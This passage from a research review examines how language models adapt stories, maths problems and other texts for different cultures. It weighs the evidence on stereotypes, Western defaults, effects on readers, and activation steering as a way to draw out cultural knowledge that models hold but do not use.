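The researchers trained the classifier on complete stories, so it could learn to depend on names and places and might fail without them even if subtler clues remained. A classifier trained on masked stories might find those clues. The 11% is a share of all the different words in the stories, many of them presumably rare, and could amount to thousands of words.

The study didn't compare the models' stories with human ones, and human authors also write about young boys who lived in villages. The five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, are fairly old or small. Newer models may vary their plots more, and asking for a story rooted in a particular place might have produced better results than a one-line prompt.

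### Counting stereotypes

Bhatt and colleagues next compared the cultural markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities. They counted a word as a stereotype if at least one rater from the region had labelled it as one. SeeGULL gives each stereotype an offensiveness score, from −1 for inoffensive to 5 for highly offensive.

Few markers matched. In GPT-4o mini's stories, Australia had the highest share of matching markers, at just under 2%. Only 61 countries had any matches. On average, the matching words were neutral or inoffensive for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, mostly in Africa and West Asia. The matches included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh.

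The paper's summary describes the markers from those 19 countries as offensive on average, but the average covers only the few markers that matched. For some countries, it may come from a single word. Syria's score of 3.67 could be the average of three raters' scores for one word, and "violent" is the only Syrian example the researchers list. The method also ignores context, so a violent storm counts the same as a violent man. The matches are useful for choosing which stories to read, but they can't show on their own that a story insults anyone.

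This method can measure whether the word "violent" appears more often in stories for Syrian children than in stories for Danish children. A Syrian parent would notice a story that portrayed Syrians as violent, but she couldn't tell from that story alone whether the word was more common in stories for Syrian children.

### The same proverb, a different plot

*Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) kept the moral of a story fixed and changed the language. Four open models wrote about 13,000 short stories based on 414 proverbs, across 15 languages. For each comparison, a model wrote one story from a proverb in English or Arabic and another from a proverb with the same moral in a different language. The researchers then converted the stories to numerical vectors and compared them to measure how similar the stories were in meaning.

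The general meaning of the stories stayed fairly stable when the proverb was translated, but the events changed. For "More haste, less speed", the model first wrote about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails. Given a translation of the proverb, it wrote about a café worker who stays calm and succeeds. For an Arabic proverb about barking dogs and a caravan that moves on, it wrote about Ahmed's caravan crossing a desert. The German version still mentions the caravan, but the model wrote about a romance writer who ignores distractions.

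These stories differ far more than Mark's and Biren's do, but the differences don't look particularly cultural, since a café is no more typical of one country than a job interview is. A model given the same proverb twice in the same language might also invent two different plots, so the right baseline is how much stories vary when the same prompt is repeated. Alshaalan and colleagues report that a different character took the active role in 96% of their 500 top-ranked pairs. But they chose those pairs partly for such changes, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the changes are.

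No human readers checked whether the stories kept their morals. For "Ignorance is bliss", one story follows an AI entrepreneur who discovers hidden risks in a product, and its counterpart follows a traditional artist who learns new techniques. Alshaalan and colleagues list the lesson as preserved, but the proverb means that people can be happier not knowing something, and neither plot seems to make that point. Anyone who knows the proverb could see this from a single story, but the pair counts as a close match by similarity score.

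## What failed adaptations cost readers, and whether to adapt at all

Nearly all the studies described so far rated texts, and very few followed the people who read them. It is hard to find evidence of plausible harms, such as a pupil giving up on a confusing maths problem or a patient following advice that a model has garbled. Much of the evidence that exists concerns unfamiliar references in general, not text written by language models.

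### Pupils

Suchdev and Lovato give two reasons why a foreign setting might make a maths problem harder. The first is mental effort. A pupil has to picture the situation in a word problem before she can do the sum, and if she has to work out what a bake sale is, she has less working memory left for the arithmetic. The second is belonging. A child who meets only foreign names and holidays may conclude that the book is meant for other children and lose interest in the subject.

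The older research behind these ideas applies only indirectly to examples like bake sales. The work on mental effort, by John Sweller and others in the 1980s and 1990s, examined the limits of working memory in general. The work on belonging includes a 2007 study of race by Walton and Cohen and a 2012 study of women in mathematics. Both examined whether university students felt they fitted in, not the wording of their exercises.

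Ntumi, Adzifome and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in Ghana, reported in *Culturally Responsive Assessment in Mathematical Word Problems and Numerical Cognition in Multilingual Education*. They gave 160 pupils maths problems set in either familiar or unfamiliar surroundings. Pupils given familiar settings averaged 7.21 and the others 5.83, a large difference for an educational study. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random pupil from the first group would outscore a random pupil from the second about 73% of the time. Pupils given familiar settings were also more engaged and less anxious.

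The researchers call their design quasi-experimental, which usually means they didn't assign pupils to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Suchdev and Lovato cite the study as evidence that unfamiliar settings increase mental effort, but the study's summary reports scores, confidence, engagement and anxiety, not effort.

The benefit was also larger for pupils with better language skills. A pupil who can't follow a sentence gains little from the local names and foods in it. *Language Ability Accounts for Ethnic Difference in Mathematics Achievement*, a study from China, is consistent with this. Minority pupils had lower maths scores than Han Chinese pupils, but the gap disappeared once the researchers took general language ability into account. For many children, a plain translation into a language they speak well may help more than changing cultural details such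 as festivals.

Smaller pieces of evidence suggest that context matters, but they don't show that cultural references are the reason. *Mathematics anxiety*, a research review, cites a well-known finding that Brazilian child street traders handled similar sums very differently at a market and in school. But a market stall differs from a classroom in many ways besides vocabulary. In *Linking Context to Concept*, a teacher observed nine Grade 9 learners and found that some real-life settings helped them, while unfamiliar references and complicated language distracted them.

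All of this evidence is about unfamiliar problems, which differ slightly from failed adaptations. A Pakistani pupil who reads about an egg hunt at Eid knows the festival and will notice the mistake. She may be confused or amused, or she may just do the sum. Suchdev and Lovato didn't give their adapted problems to any pupils, although they plan to survey native speakers.

### Writers

The best measurements of how a model changes its users' own writing come from an autocomplete experiment. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had each lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers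 randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey after the cursor, at most ten words at a time. Writers pressed Tab to accept a suggestion.

The model had the topic but not the writer's country, so this was a test without cultural prompting. It always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food, and Christmas first for a festival. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something recognizably Indian.

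| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy at guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, leave emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The most striking result comes from the emails. They don't mention biryani or Bollywood stars, which would reveal where the writer is from, but a program could usually tell Indian emails from American ones when people wrote without suggestions. With suggestions, the program did little better than always guessing India, which would have been right about 55% of the time.

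Some of this similarity arises because GPT-4o wrote much of both groups' text. Its suggestions supplied 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. The texts also became more similar within each country. To measure how far each group moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Indians' assisted texts moved 0.22 standard deviations toward Americans' unassisted texts, and Americans' assisted texts moved 0.12 toward Indians' unassisted texts. The researchers expected the Indian shift to be larger, but both shifts are small.

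They also compared descriptions of the same festival. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, honouring cows and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and "happiness and warmth", phrases that could equally describe Christmas. The contrast is real, but the researchers slightly overstate it. They say that firecrackers were missing from the assisted texts, but their own assisted example has people lighting diyas and bursting fireworks.

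Another of the paper's headline claims, that Americans gained more from the suggestions, has less support. Indians saved about 99 seconds per text and Americans about 71, and the difference could be due to chance. The claim rests instead on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. That speed includes words people typed themselves, so accepting more suggestions, as Indians did, lowers the figure even if each suggestion saves just as much time. Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts (63.5%, against 59.4%). The researchers call this gap significant, but they tested it by treating 100 random resamples of their data as 100 new observations. The resamples varied enough that this gap could easily be due to chance too.

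The researchers are cautious about whether suggestions changed what people wrote about, because the groups were small. Three of the 36 Indians who received suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without them. The share who chose Christmas was 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without, and the share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without.

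The experiment measured a change in style. It didn't measure things that would help show whether the change is harmful, such as whether the writers minded or whether an Indian boss would have thought worse of the email. Agarwal and colleagues fear that Western suggestions will make people feel that their own culture is inferior, and that the resulting prose will become training data for later models, a pattern they call "AI colonialism". They may be right, but four short texts per person, written in a single sitting, are not enough evidence to confirm it.

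The study also tested people composing their own texts rather than a model adapting a finished one. It is relevant here mainly because it shows GPT-4o's defaults when nobody told it who was writing.

### Patients

A bad substitution could do the most damage in medicine. Doctors often tell people with advanced kidney disease to limit foods high in potassium, such as avocados. Suppose a hospital asks a model to adapt a leaflet for readers in a part of West Africa where people eat far more plantain than avocado. Keeping the avocado would be accurate but nearly useless, because the leaflet wouldn't warn readers about plantain, which is also high in potassium. Replacing it with apples would make the leaflet wrong, because apples are low in potassium. The replacement needs to be high in potassium, and a model that looks for a familiar fruit could miss that.

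This harm is feared, but the experiments above involved pupils and online writers and didn't test how often a model would make such a mistake or whether a patient would act on it. Still, the example shows why a rule against adapting medical texts wouldn't be safe either.

### What schools already use

India is running the largest programme described here. The government calls it a translation programme and doesn't mention cultural adaptation. The Ministry of Education (2024) told parliament that a machine translation unit at the national textbook council, NCERT, was translating "various books" into the 22 languages listed in the constitution. By March 2026, NCERT had used AI to translate its Grade 1 and 2 textbooks into 22 Indian languages, according to the Press Information Bureau's *AI in Education* (2026).

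*NCERT to Rashtrapati Bhavan, Doordashan* (Chettri, 2026) reports that Anuvadini, a translation tool that began at the government's technical education council, is now translating all of NCERT's textbooks. About 3,000 language experts work on the system, and both a language expert and a subject expert check each translation. One checker, Sanjay Mandal, who was working on Class 6 books in Bengali, said a book would take a month or two without AI and a third of that time with it. A colleague put the tool's error rate at 20–30% but did not say what counts as an error.

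An Indian textbook needs less adapting for Indian pupils than an American maths problem does, because it already uses rupees and Indian names. But a Grade 1 story about the monsoon will mean something different to a child in the cold desert of Ladakh than to one in Kerala, and translation alone won't change that.

Khan Academy, an American education charity, offers teachers an assistant called Khanmigo, which drafts lesson plans, marking guides and opening activities. According to Khan Academy's *Khanmigo for Teachers Now Available in Pilot in 180+ Countries* (2024, since updated), the assistant reached India in Hindi and English in November 2024 and more than 180 countries by December 2025. Only learners and parents in the United States can use the student version, so an Indian pupil sees Khanmigo's output through a teacher.

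The same page advertises "no prompting required" to teachers. This is convenient, but it means the software's designers decide what the model knows about the class. The autocomplete experiment also worked this way, and it used GPT-4o, the model that Khan Academy's *What's New for the 2025-26 School Year* says Khanmigo is based on. Khanmigo may well give the model more context than the experiment did. If it doesn't, a teacher in Lucknow who asks for a lively way to begin a lesson on fractions could get an example about pizza.

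### The case for adapting

The people who would gain most from adapted texts often have nobody to adapt them by hand. Freitas and Lopes Cardoso describe Guinea-Bissau, where schools teach in Portuguese but only a minority speak it fluently. Most people use a creole with no official status or standard spelling. A school there can't easily hire someone to rewrite its books for local children, so the realistic alternative to a model's imperfect version is often the unchanged Lisbon edition. For that reason, Suchdev and Lovato argue against withholding such tools from poorly funded schools, even though they found many faults in the models' work. They want people to review the output.

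In The African Mirror, Baidoo-Anu and Raji criticize cultural bias in West Africa's school-leaving exams and point out that Ghana's police, armed forces and immigration service all require passes in English and mathematics. A candidate who loses a few marks because of an unfamiliar reference may therefore miss out on a job.

Leaving a text alone is not neutral either. American test designers have long tried to be fair by removing all cultural references, which amounts to generalizing everything. EdTrust's *Racially & Culturally Inclusive State Assessments* (2024) argues that this instead reinforces the dominant white culture. Faulkner-Bond and Kannan, in *Student Reactions to Culturally Responsive Mathematics Assessment Items*, note that others have also begun to question this practice. The argument is persuasive at least in that a problem about a weekly allowance and a drive to the shopping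 centre looks culture-free only to someone who grew up with both.

### The case against substitution

The objection to adaptation is mostly an objection to substitution, which removes details of the original culture. If a model changes every Thanksgiving to Diwali, an Indian reader could read many American books without learning that Thanksgiving exists. People read foreign books partly to find out how foreigners live. They can look up an unexplained holiday, but they won't know to look up one that the model has replaced. This argument is close to Venuti's ethical reason for preferring translations that bring the reader to the text.

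Substitution may not treat the target culture much better. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American professional body that Suchdev and Lovato cite, warns that teaching has to go beyond pupils' names, cultural foods and festivities, which are the things models are best at. An Indian child whose adapted exercises show Priya buying sweets for Diwali week after week gets a shallow picture of India, and one that leaves out her own community if she is Christian or Muslim.

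A human translator who domesticates a novel affects that novel's readers, but a model can domesticate texts for thousands of classrooms, and it tends to use the same few names each time. UNESCO warned of a threat to "linguistic and cultural diversities" for broadly similar reasons in its 2023 guidance on AI in education. Human review should help, but Suchdev and Lovato point out that busy teachers see less reason to check an adaptation the more plausible it looks.

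No one knows how much readers lose this way. The autocomplete study found blander descriptions of Diwali but didn't test what readers learned from them. The claim that children miss a chance to learn about other cultures is reasonable and would be simple to test. One class could read the original story and another the adapted version, and both could then be asked what they remember.

Much of the disagreement goes away when both sides consider the same kind of text. A bake sale in a maths exercise only supplies numbers, so a pupil loses almost nothing if it becomes a samosa stall. The objection to substitution is weak in such exercises, provided that the new details make sense and vary between exercises. It is strong for novels and history lessons, because the foreign details are a large part of why people read them.

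### Keeping the item and explaining it

Translators have always had a middle course, keeping a cultural reference and explaining it. Freitas and Lopes Cardoso give the example of a Portuguese sentence about two people who met at the *queima das fitas* ("burning of the ribbons"). Their English version keeps the name and adds that this is a traditional Portuguese academic celebration. The reader can understand the sentence, which keeps its Portuguese setting, and the translator doesn't have to find an English equivalent for the festival.

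Explaining a cultural reference within the text gives pupils more to read. An explained version of the maths problem about Sharon and the tooth fairy might begin, "The tooth fairy, who in American stories pays children for the teeth they lose, left Sharon $5.00." The explanation adds eleven words before the arithmetic starts, and none of them help with the answer. Weak readers would find the extra words hardest, and they already seem to gain least from a familiar setting. Software could put the explanation outside the text for those who want it.

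Neither the Ghanaian study nor the autocomplete experiment tested the effect of explaining a reference, so for now we have to judge whether the added clarity justifies a longer sentence. I expect few complaints about an extra clause in a bedtime story, but in a timed exam it could leave a slow reader without enough time for the next question.

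## Whether models lack cultural knowledge or fail to use it

If a model leaves "raspberry" in a wine review for Chinese readers, it may lack knowledge of which fruits are familiar to them, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. The review looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A better prompt or a steering vector could draw out unused knowledge at the time of use. Missing knowledge has to come from outside the model, which usually means new data and further training. Zou and colleagues' forecast that models will need fine-tuning is therefore more convincing if the knowledge is missing.

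Researchers can look for unused knowledge by asking the same question again in a more helpful way. If the model now answers correctly, and isn't guessing, it already had the knowledge. A second wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because another wording might have worked.

### Where the default comes from

Without instructions about culture, a model tends to use Western names, foods and customs. The survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this to training, because a model trained mostly on text from a few countries learns their norms. It cites a 2024 study by Tarek Naous and colleagues, *Having Beer after Prayer?*, as evidence that models may favor Western names and things over Arab ones even when working in Arabic.

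OLMo-7B is a small model whose training text is public, so researchers can check what it was trained on. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had it write about food and clothing for 110 cultures and traced the items it mentioned back to that text. When a culture appeared often in the text, the model produced more items that it had memorized in connection with that culture. It also favoured a few very common items whatever culture the prompt named, much as the recipe models defaulted to onion, garlic and salt.

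More text about a culture doesn't always help, however. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) draws on 58,086 names and things associated with Arab or Western culture, each in Arabic and English. Models handled the two cultures more equally in English than in Arabic. In Arabic, they had trouble with some very common items that have more than one meaning. Arabic has no capital letters, so the woman's name Amal looks the same as the ordinary word for "hope". Models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common string of letters often gets its own token, which then represents all of the string's meanings. The problem was worse in models with larger Arabic vocabularies. Models had similar trouble with words that Arabic shares with other languages in the same script.

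Developers train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and often to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this later training strengthens the American default. The researchers wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the number for the emergency services, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. Only the language hinted at where the person asking might live.

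Some countries share an answer with the United States by coincidence, so the researchers subtracted the share of American answers they would expect anyway:

US bias = observed share of American answers − expected share

In the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, for an average bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. Several of the models were from late 2025.

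In the milder and more common form of this bias, the model gave the correct local answer but needlessly added the American one. This happened in 17.5% of responses. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, one model answered a French question about when "the constitution" was signed with 17 September 1787, the date the US Constitution was signed.

The researchers also compared base models with versions of the same models that had been through the later training. The later versions had a higher US bias in every model family. They also listed more possible answers per question, and this increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the rise in US bias. A model that lists several countries' answers to be helpful usually includes the American one. The comparison can't show how much of the change comes from training on human preferences, because the later versions were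 also trained on example instructions with good answers.

The default also depends on the topic. US bias was about 0.23 to 0.30 for questions about language, government and infrastructure, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture, which are closer to what a cultural adaptation changes. On leisure and culture questions, the models leaned toward the most populous countries that speak the language. Across the whole test, Spanish answers favoured Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States over Honduras and Bolivia. A Honduran reader may therefore be more likely to get Mexican details than American ones.

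### The colour of a pumpkin

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question included "in Japan". The model had the right fact but didn't use it when the language of the question was the only clue to the country.

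To measure how common this is, the team wrote questions with two options, one of them American and the other from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. They asked each question in English and in the local language, with and without a sentence naming the country:

| | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| English | "In which city do I most likely live?" Chicago or Istanbul | "I live in Turkey." Then the same question |
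| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | The sentence and the question, both in Turkish |

The bottom-left cell is the implicit setting, in which the model has to infer the culture from the language. Both cells on the right are explicit. The explicit–implicit gap compares the top right with the bottom left:

gap = P(local answer | country + English question) − P(local answer | translated question)

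P is the probability that the model gives the local answer. If a model picks Istanbul 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 points. It was 37 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 20 points with 70 billion. For Google's open model Gemma 2, it was 35 points with 9 billion weights and 22 points with 27 billion. The largest gap was 68 points, for the small model Aya in Bengali.

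These averages combine four sets of questions that differ a good deal. The figures for the smaller Gemma show how much:

| Questions | Local answers, country not named | Local answers, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Which city do I live in? | 43% | 100% |
| Which name is probably mine? | 61% | 91% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws, written by an OpenAI model | 56% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 86% |

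With two options, guessing would score 50%. The city question becomes trivial once the prompt mentions Turkey, and it is somewhat reasonable for a model not to guess where a stranger lives. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when the prompt named no country. The last two rows are better evidence about cultural adaptation, and they suggest a gap of 11 to 23 points for this model.

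The formula also changes both the language and whether the country is named, so Aya may have done badly in Bengali partly because its Bengali is poor. But Veselovsky and colleagues also tested putting a single cultural word before the question instead of naming the country, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey. The gap shrank dramatically for every model and language, which weak language skills alone can't explain.

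If one word can shift a model toward a culture, a source text may shift it toward the culture the text came from. Suppose a teacher wants to adapt an American story for Turkish pupils. The story is full of American words, and her request may mention Turkey only once. None of the experiments tested whether a source text has this effect.

Naming the country also has drawbacks. The team had five models complete 24 open-ended tasks, such as writing a bedtime story or a letter from a pirate, 30 times each. The texts were more alike when the prompt named the country. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the smaller Gemma's similarity score rose from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o's rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. Some increase is natural, because 30 stories set in Turkey have more in common than 30 stories that could be set anywhere. GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the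 texts as more stereotyped when the prompt named the country.

### Language skill and cultural knowledge

A model may answer a question about Nepal wrongly in Nepali because it lacks the fact or because its Nepali is weak. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions concerned the culture of a country where people speak the language, and others had nothing to do with any culture. A model's results on the neutral questions show how much it suffers from working in the language at all, so the researchers subtracted that effect:

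knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on neutral questions)

The two sets of questions might not be equally hard, so the researchers didn't subtract percentages. They used a standard model from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On neutral questions, ability was on average 0.79 higher in English than in the local language. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and an ability 0.79 higher raises that chance to 69%.

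In Chinese, models did 0.44 worse than in English on neutral questions but 0.48 better on cultural ones. The knowledge gap is therefore 0.48 − (−0.44), or 0.92 in favour of Chinese. In Telugu and Nepali together, models did 1.22 worse than in English on neutral questions but only 0.27 worse on cultural ones, a gap of 0.95 in favour of the local languages. They handled local topics in these two languages far better than their general weakness in them would predict. The gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

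Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have cultural knowledge but fail to use it because their language skills are poor. Translation could also explain some of the result. The neutral questions came from an English exam collection and were translated into the other languages, whereas the cultural questions came from local sources and were translated into English. If translation makes any question slightly harder, the formula would show a local advantage even if culture made no difference. Native speakers discarded poor English translations of the cultural questions, which should limit this problem but may not remove it.

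The newest commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language, even without correction. Someone adapting a text for Greek readers might therefore get better results by writing the prompt in Greek. But every cultural question named the country, so these results provide little evidence of whether the models would have inferred it themselves.

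### Steering with a vector

Naming a country changes the model's internal state as it processes the prompt. Activation steering is meant to make the same change directly, without naming the country. At each of the model's processing stages, called layers, this state is a list of several thousand numbers.

Veselovsky and colleagues tested which layers of Gemma use a named country to choose an answer. They ran the model on a prompt that named a country, copied its internal state at one layer, and pasted that state into a run on a second prompt that didn't name one. Pasting at an early layer had little effect, while pasting at a late layer made the model repeat its answer to the first prompt. Pasting between about layers 23 and 30 of 42 made the model give the answer to the second prompt that fit the country named in the first, so the country seems to affect the choice of answer around those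 layers.

They then built a steering vector in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many prompts that named the country and averaged its states at one layer.
2. They did the same for matching prompts that didn't name it.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first.

In symbols, where h is the model's state at that layer:

v = mean of h (country named) − mean of h (country not named)

When the model writes a new text, the software adds the vector to its state:

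h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If it is negative, it pushes the model away from the culture.

Suppose the state had only two numbers. Two prompts that begin "I live in Turkey" produce the states (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Without that sentence, the same prompts produce (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average (3, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 1).

A new question that doesn't mention Turkey produces the state (1, 4). Suppose the model picks Istanbul over Chicago whenever the first number is above 3. With α at 0, the state doesn't change and the model picks Chicago. With α at 1, the state becomes (4, 5) and it picks Istanbul. With α at 50, the state becomes (151, 54), far from any state that ordinary text produces, and the model may write nonsense.

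The vector also moved the second number. If that number was related to formality, steering would make the text more formal without anyone asking for it.

In the real experiment, steering recovered part of what naming the country achieves. These are the smaller Gemma's shares of local answers:

| Country | Not named | Not named, with steering | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
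| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Steering closed about a quarter of the gap for France and three-fifths for Bangladesh and Russia. The team used whichever layer and strength worked best for each country, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Still, the results are good evidence of unused knowledge. A vector computed only from questions about people's names also improved the answers on food, festivals and other topics. The vector can't have carried facts about those topics, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

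With two options, a vector could also produce the local answer by steering the model away from anything American. The team therefore used five options from five countries, and tested each culture with the average of the other cultures' vectors. Local answers rose from 29% to 57% for Russia and from 23% to 29% for France, still far below the roughly 90% that the model reached when the prompt named the country. The vectors seem to share a weak general push toward whatever culture the language suggests.

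In open-ended writing, steered texts were nearly as varied as texts from prompts that didn't name a country. In every language except French, GPT-4o judged the steered texts less stereotyped than texts from prompts that named the country. It also judged them more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish.

The sample texts are less reassuring, because some describe another country's culture. When asked for a traditional dance, the vector for Turkey produced the dabke, which the model itself placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in southern India. The vector for Russia produced a recipe for borscht, labelled Ukrainian. The recipe models in the Jamaican couscous study also confused neighbouring countries, even though their prompts, unlike these, named the country.

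### Olive oil, tea and sanctions

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University investigated whether models localize poorly because they lack cultural knowledge or because that knowledge isn't drawn out. They built more selective steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's state as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Each number, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable subject. In the toy example, a sparse autoencoder would ideally give Turkey and formality separate features, so a researcher could increase one without changing the other.

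The team collected 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries, roughly half from an existing dataset and half from GPT-4.1. They recorded which features each statement activated and then looked for the features that best revealed the country. For this they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log₂ [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

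Here a is the feature's activity, c is the country, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Suppose half the statements are about Japan and half are about the United States. A rice feature that is active for every statement about Japan and none about the United States has a mutual information of 1 bit, because its activity always identifies the country. A breakfast feature that is active for half the statements about each country scores 0. The team kept the highest-scoring features until they accounted for a tenth of the total.

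For each country, they averaged the activity of these features over all of that country's statements, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the result back into an ordinary steering vector. They added this vector to the model's state as before, at every layer in the smaller set-ups.

Some of the features make sense. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share one for olives and olive oil. A tea feature is active for 18 of the 22 countries and strongest for England, China and Turkey. Russia's most distinctive features mostly concern sanctions and international relations, which probably reflects English-language news more than life in Russia. The feature descriptions are generated automatically and can be wrong; one of Australia's top features, for example, has a label about India.

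The team also used these features to measure which countries the model defaults to. When the prompt named no country, 60% of Gemma's texts were closest to the United States (33.1%) or the United Kingdom (26.9%). This overstates how American or British the texts were, because the method matches every text to one of the 22 countries, even a poem about a lighthouse that could be set almost anywhere. The prompts were also in English.

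To test steering, the researchers used the same 24 writing tasks as Veselovsky and colleagues. They compared steered texts whose prompts named no country with unsteered texts whose prompts began with "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models judged each pair, and disagreements counted as ties. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, the steered text won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. On rarity, meaning the use of less well-known cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. When the researchers combined steering with naming the country, the resulting texts beat those that relied on the country's name alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness.

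This is the most favourable result for steering so far, and it supports the idea that models have cultural knowledge they don't use. But there are reasons to discount it. It comes from the best of six combinations of model and autoencoder. For each country, the researchers also chose the lowest steering strength at which steered texts stayed reasonably fluent and outscored texts from prompts that named the country. Some of the steered texts' later advantage is therefore a result of how the strength was chosen, unless the researchers chose it using different texts, which they don't mention doing.

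The judges may also have rewarded exotic details. In one task, the model wrote a story about a boy and his kite for Egypt. When the prompt only named the country, the boy was called Youssef and flew a red and gold kite from his grandfather. When the researchers added steering, he became Ka-Ra, whose wooden kite had hieroglyphs and a picture of the god Horus. The judges scored the second version higher for both faithfulness and rarity, though an Egyptian parent might well prefer the first. For India, the model reviewed a tea maker when the prompt only named the country, and a "Divine Flute" from the house of Lord Krishna when steering was added. The researchers didn't measure stereotyping or ask people from the countries to read the texts.

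Results also varied by country. On faithfulness, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3 for Thailand, but won only 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. Adding the country's name reversed the result for Egypt, to 13 wins and 5 losses. The researchers suggest that the vector contained relevant knowledge but didn't identify the country clearly enough.

All the models in these two sets of steering experiments are small open ones from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion weights. Steering requires access to a model's internal state, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. A teacher who uses ChatGPT therefore can't add a steering vector, though they can still name a country in the prompt.

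The biggest limitation for this report is that the models were writing freely, not adapting a given text. An adaptation has to keep most of the original, but a steering vector affects every word alike. It might make a wine review more Chinese, but it wouldn't limit the change to "raspberry", and it could just as easily alter the vintage or the region.

### Smaller gains

Steering did much less for Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* describes their entry in SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language technology. They steered Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 72 billion weights, as it answered multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries. The winning team scored 97%, and they came seventh of 17 teams with 87%.

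Steering contributed little to that score. In later tests, it added at most 1.5 points for any combination of language and region, and it made some combinations worse. The average change was below half a point. The best layer to steer depended on the type of question and the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, it was layer 2 or 3. The team had used layer 26 in the competition because it looked best on the practice data.

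This was a rather weak test of cultural steering, because the vectors came from ordinary sentences in each language and not from anything about culture. Mexico, Spain and Ecuador therefore all had the same vector. The team even used a vector computed from Malay for Chinese speakers in Singapore, and one from Kabyle, a Berber language, for Arabic speakers in Algeria. The competition prompt also named the region, which left less unused knowledge for steering to draw out. The study is better evidence against using language as a stand-in for culture than against steering in general.

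*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) learns the vector instead of computing it from averages. It uses pairs of answers, one better suited to the culture than the other, and repeatedly adjusts a vector in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The model's weights never change, so the fix is still applied while the model runs. Preparing the vector took about ten minutes on eight processors for the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has 2 billion weights.

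The researchers tested this model on questions about 15 cultures, with and without the country's name, and the table combines the results from both kinds of prompt. A language model scored the written answers out of 10. "Simple steering" refers to the difference of averages described earlier.

| Language | Multiple choice, no steering | Multiple choice, YaPO | Written, no steering | Written, simple steering | Written, YaPO |
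|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36% | 50% | 6.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Spanish | 25% | 39% | 5.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Portuguese | 24% | 42% | 5.5 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Arabic | 19% | 25% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
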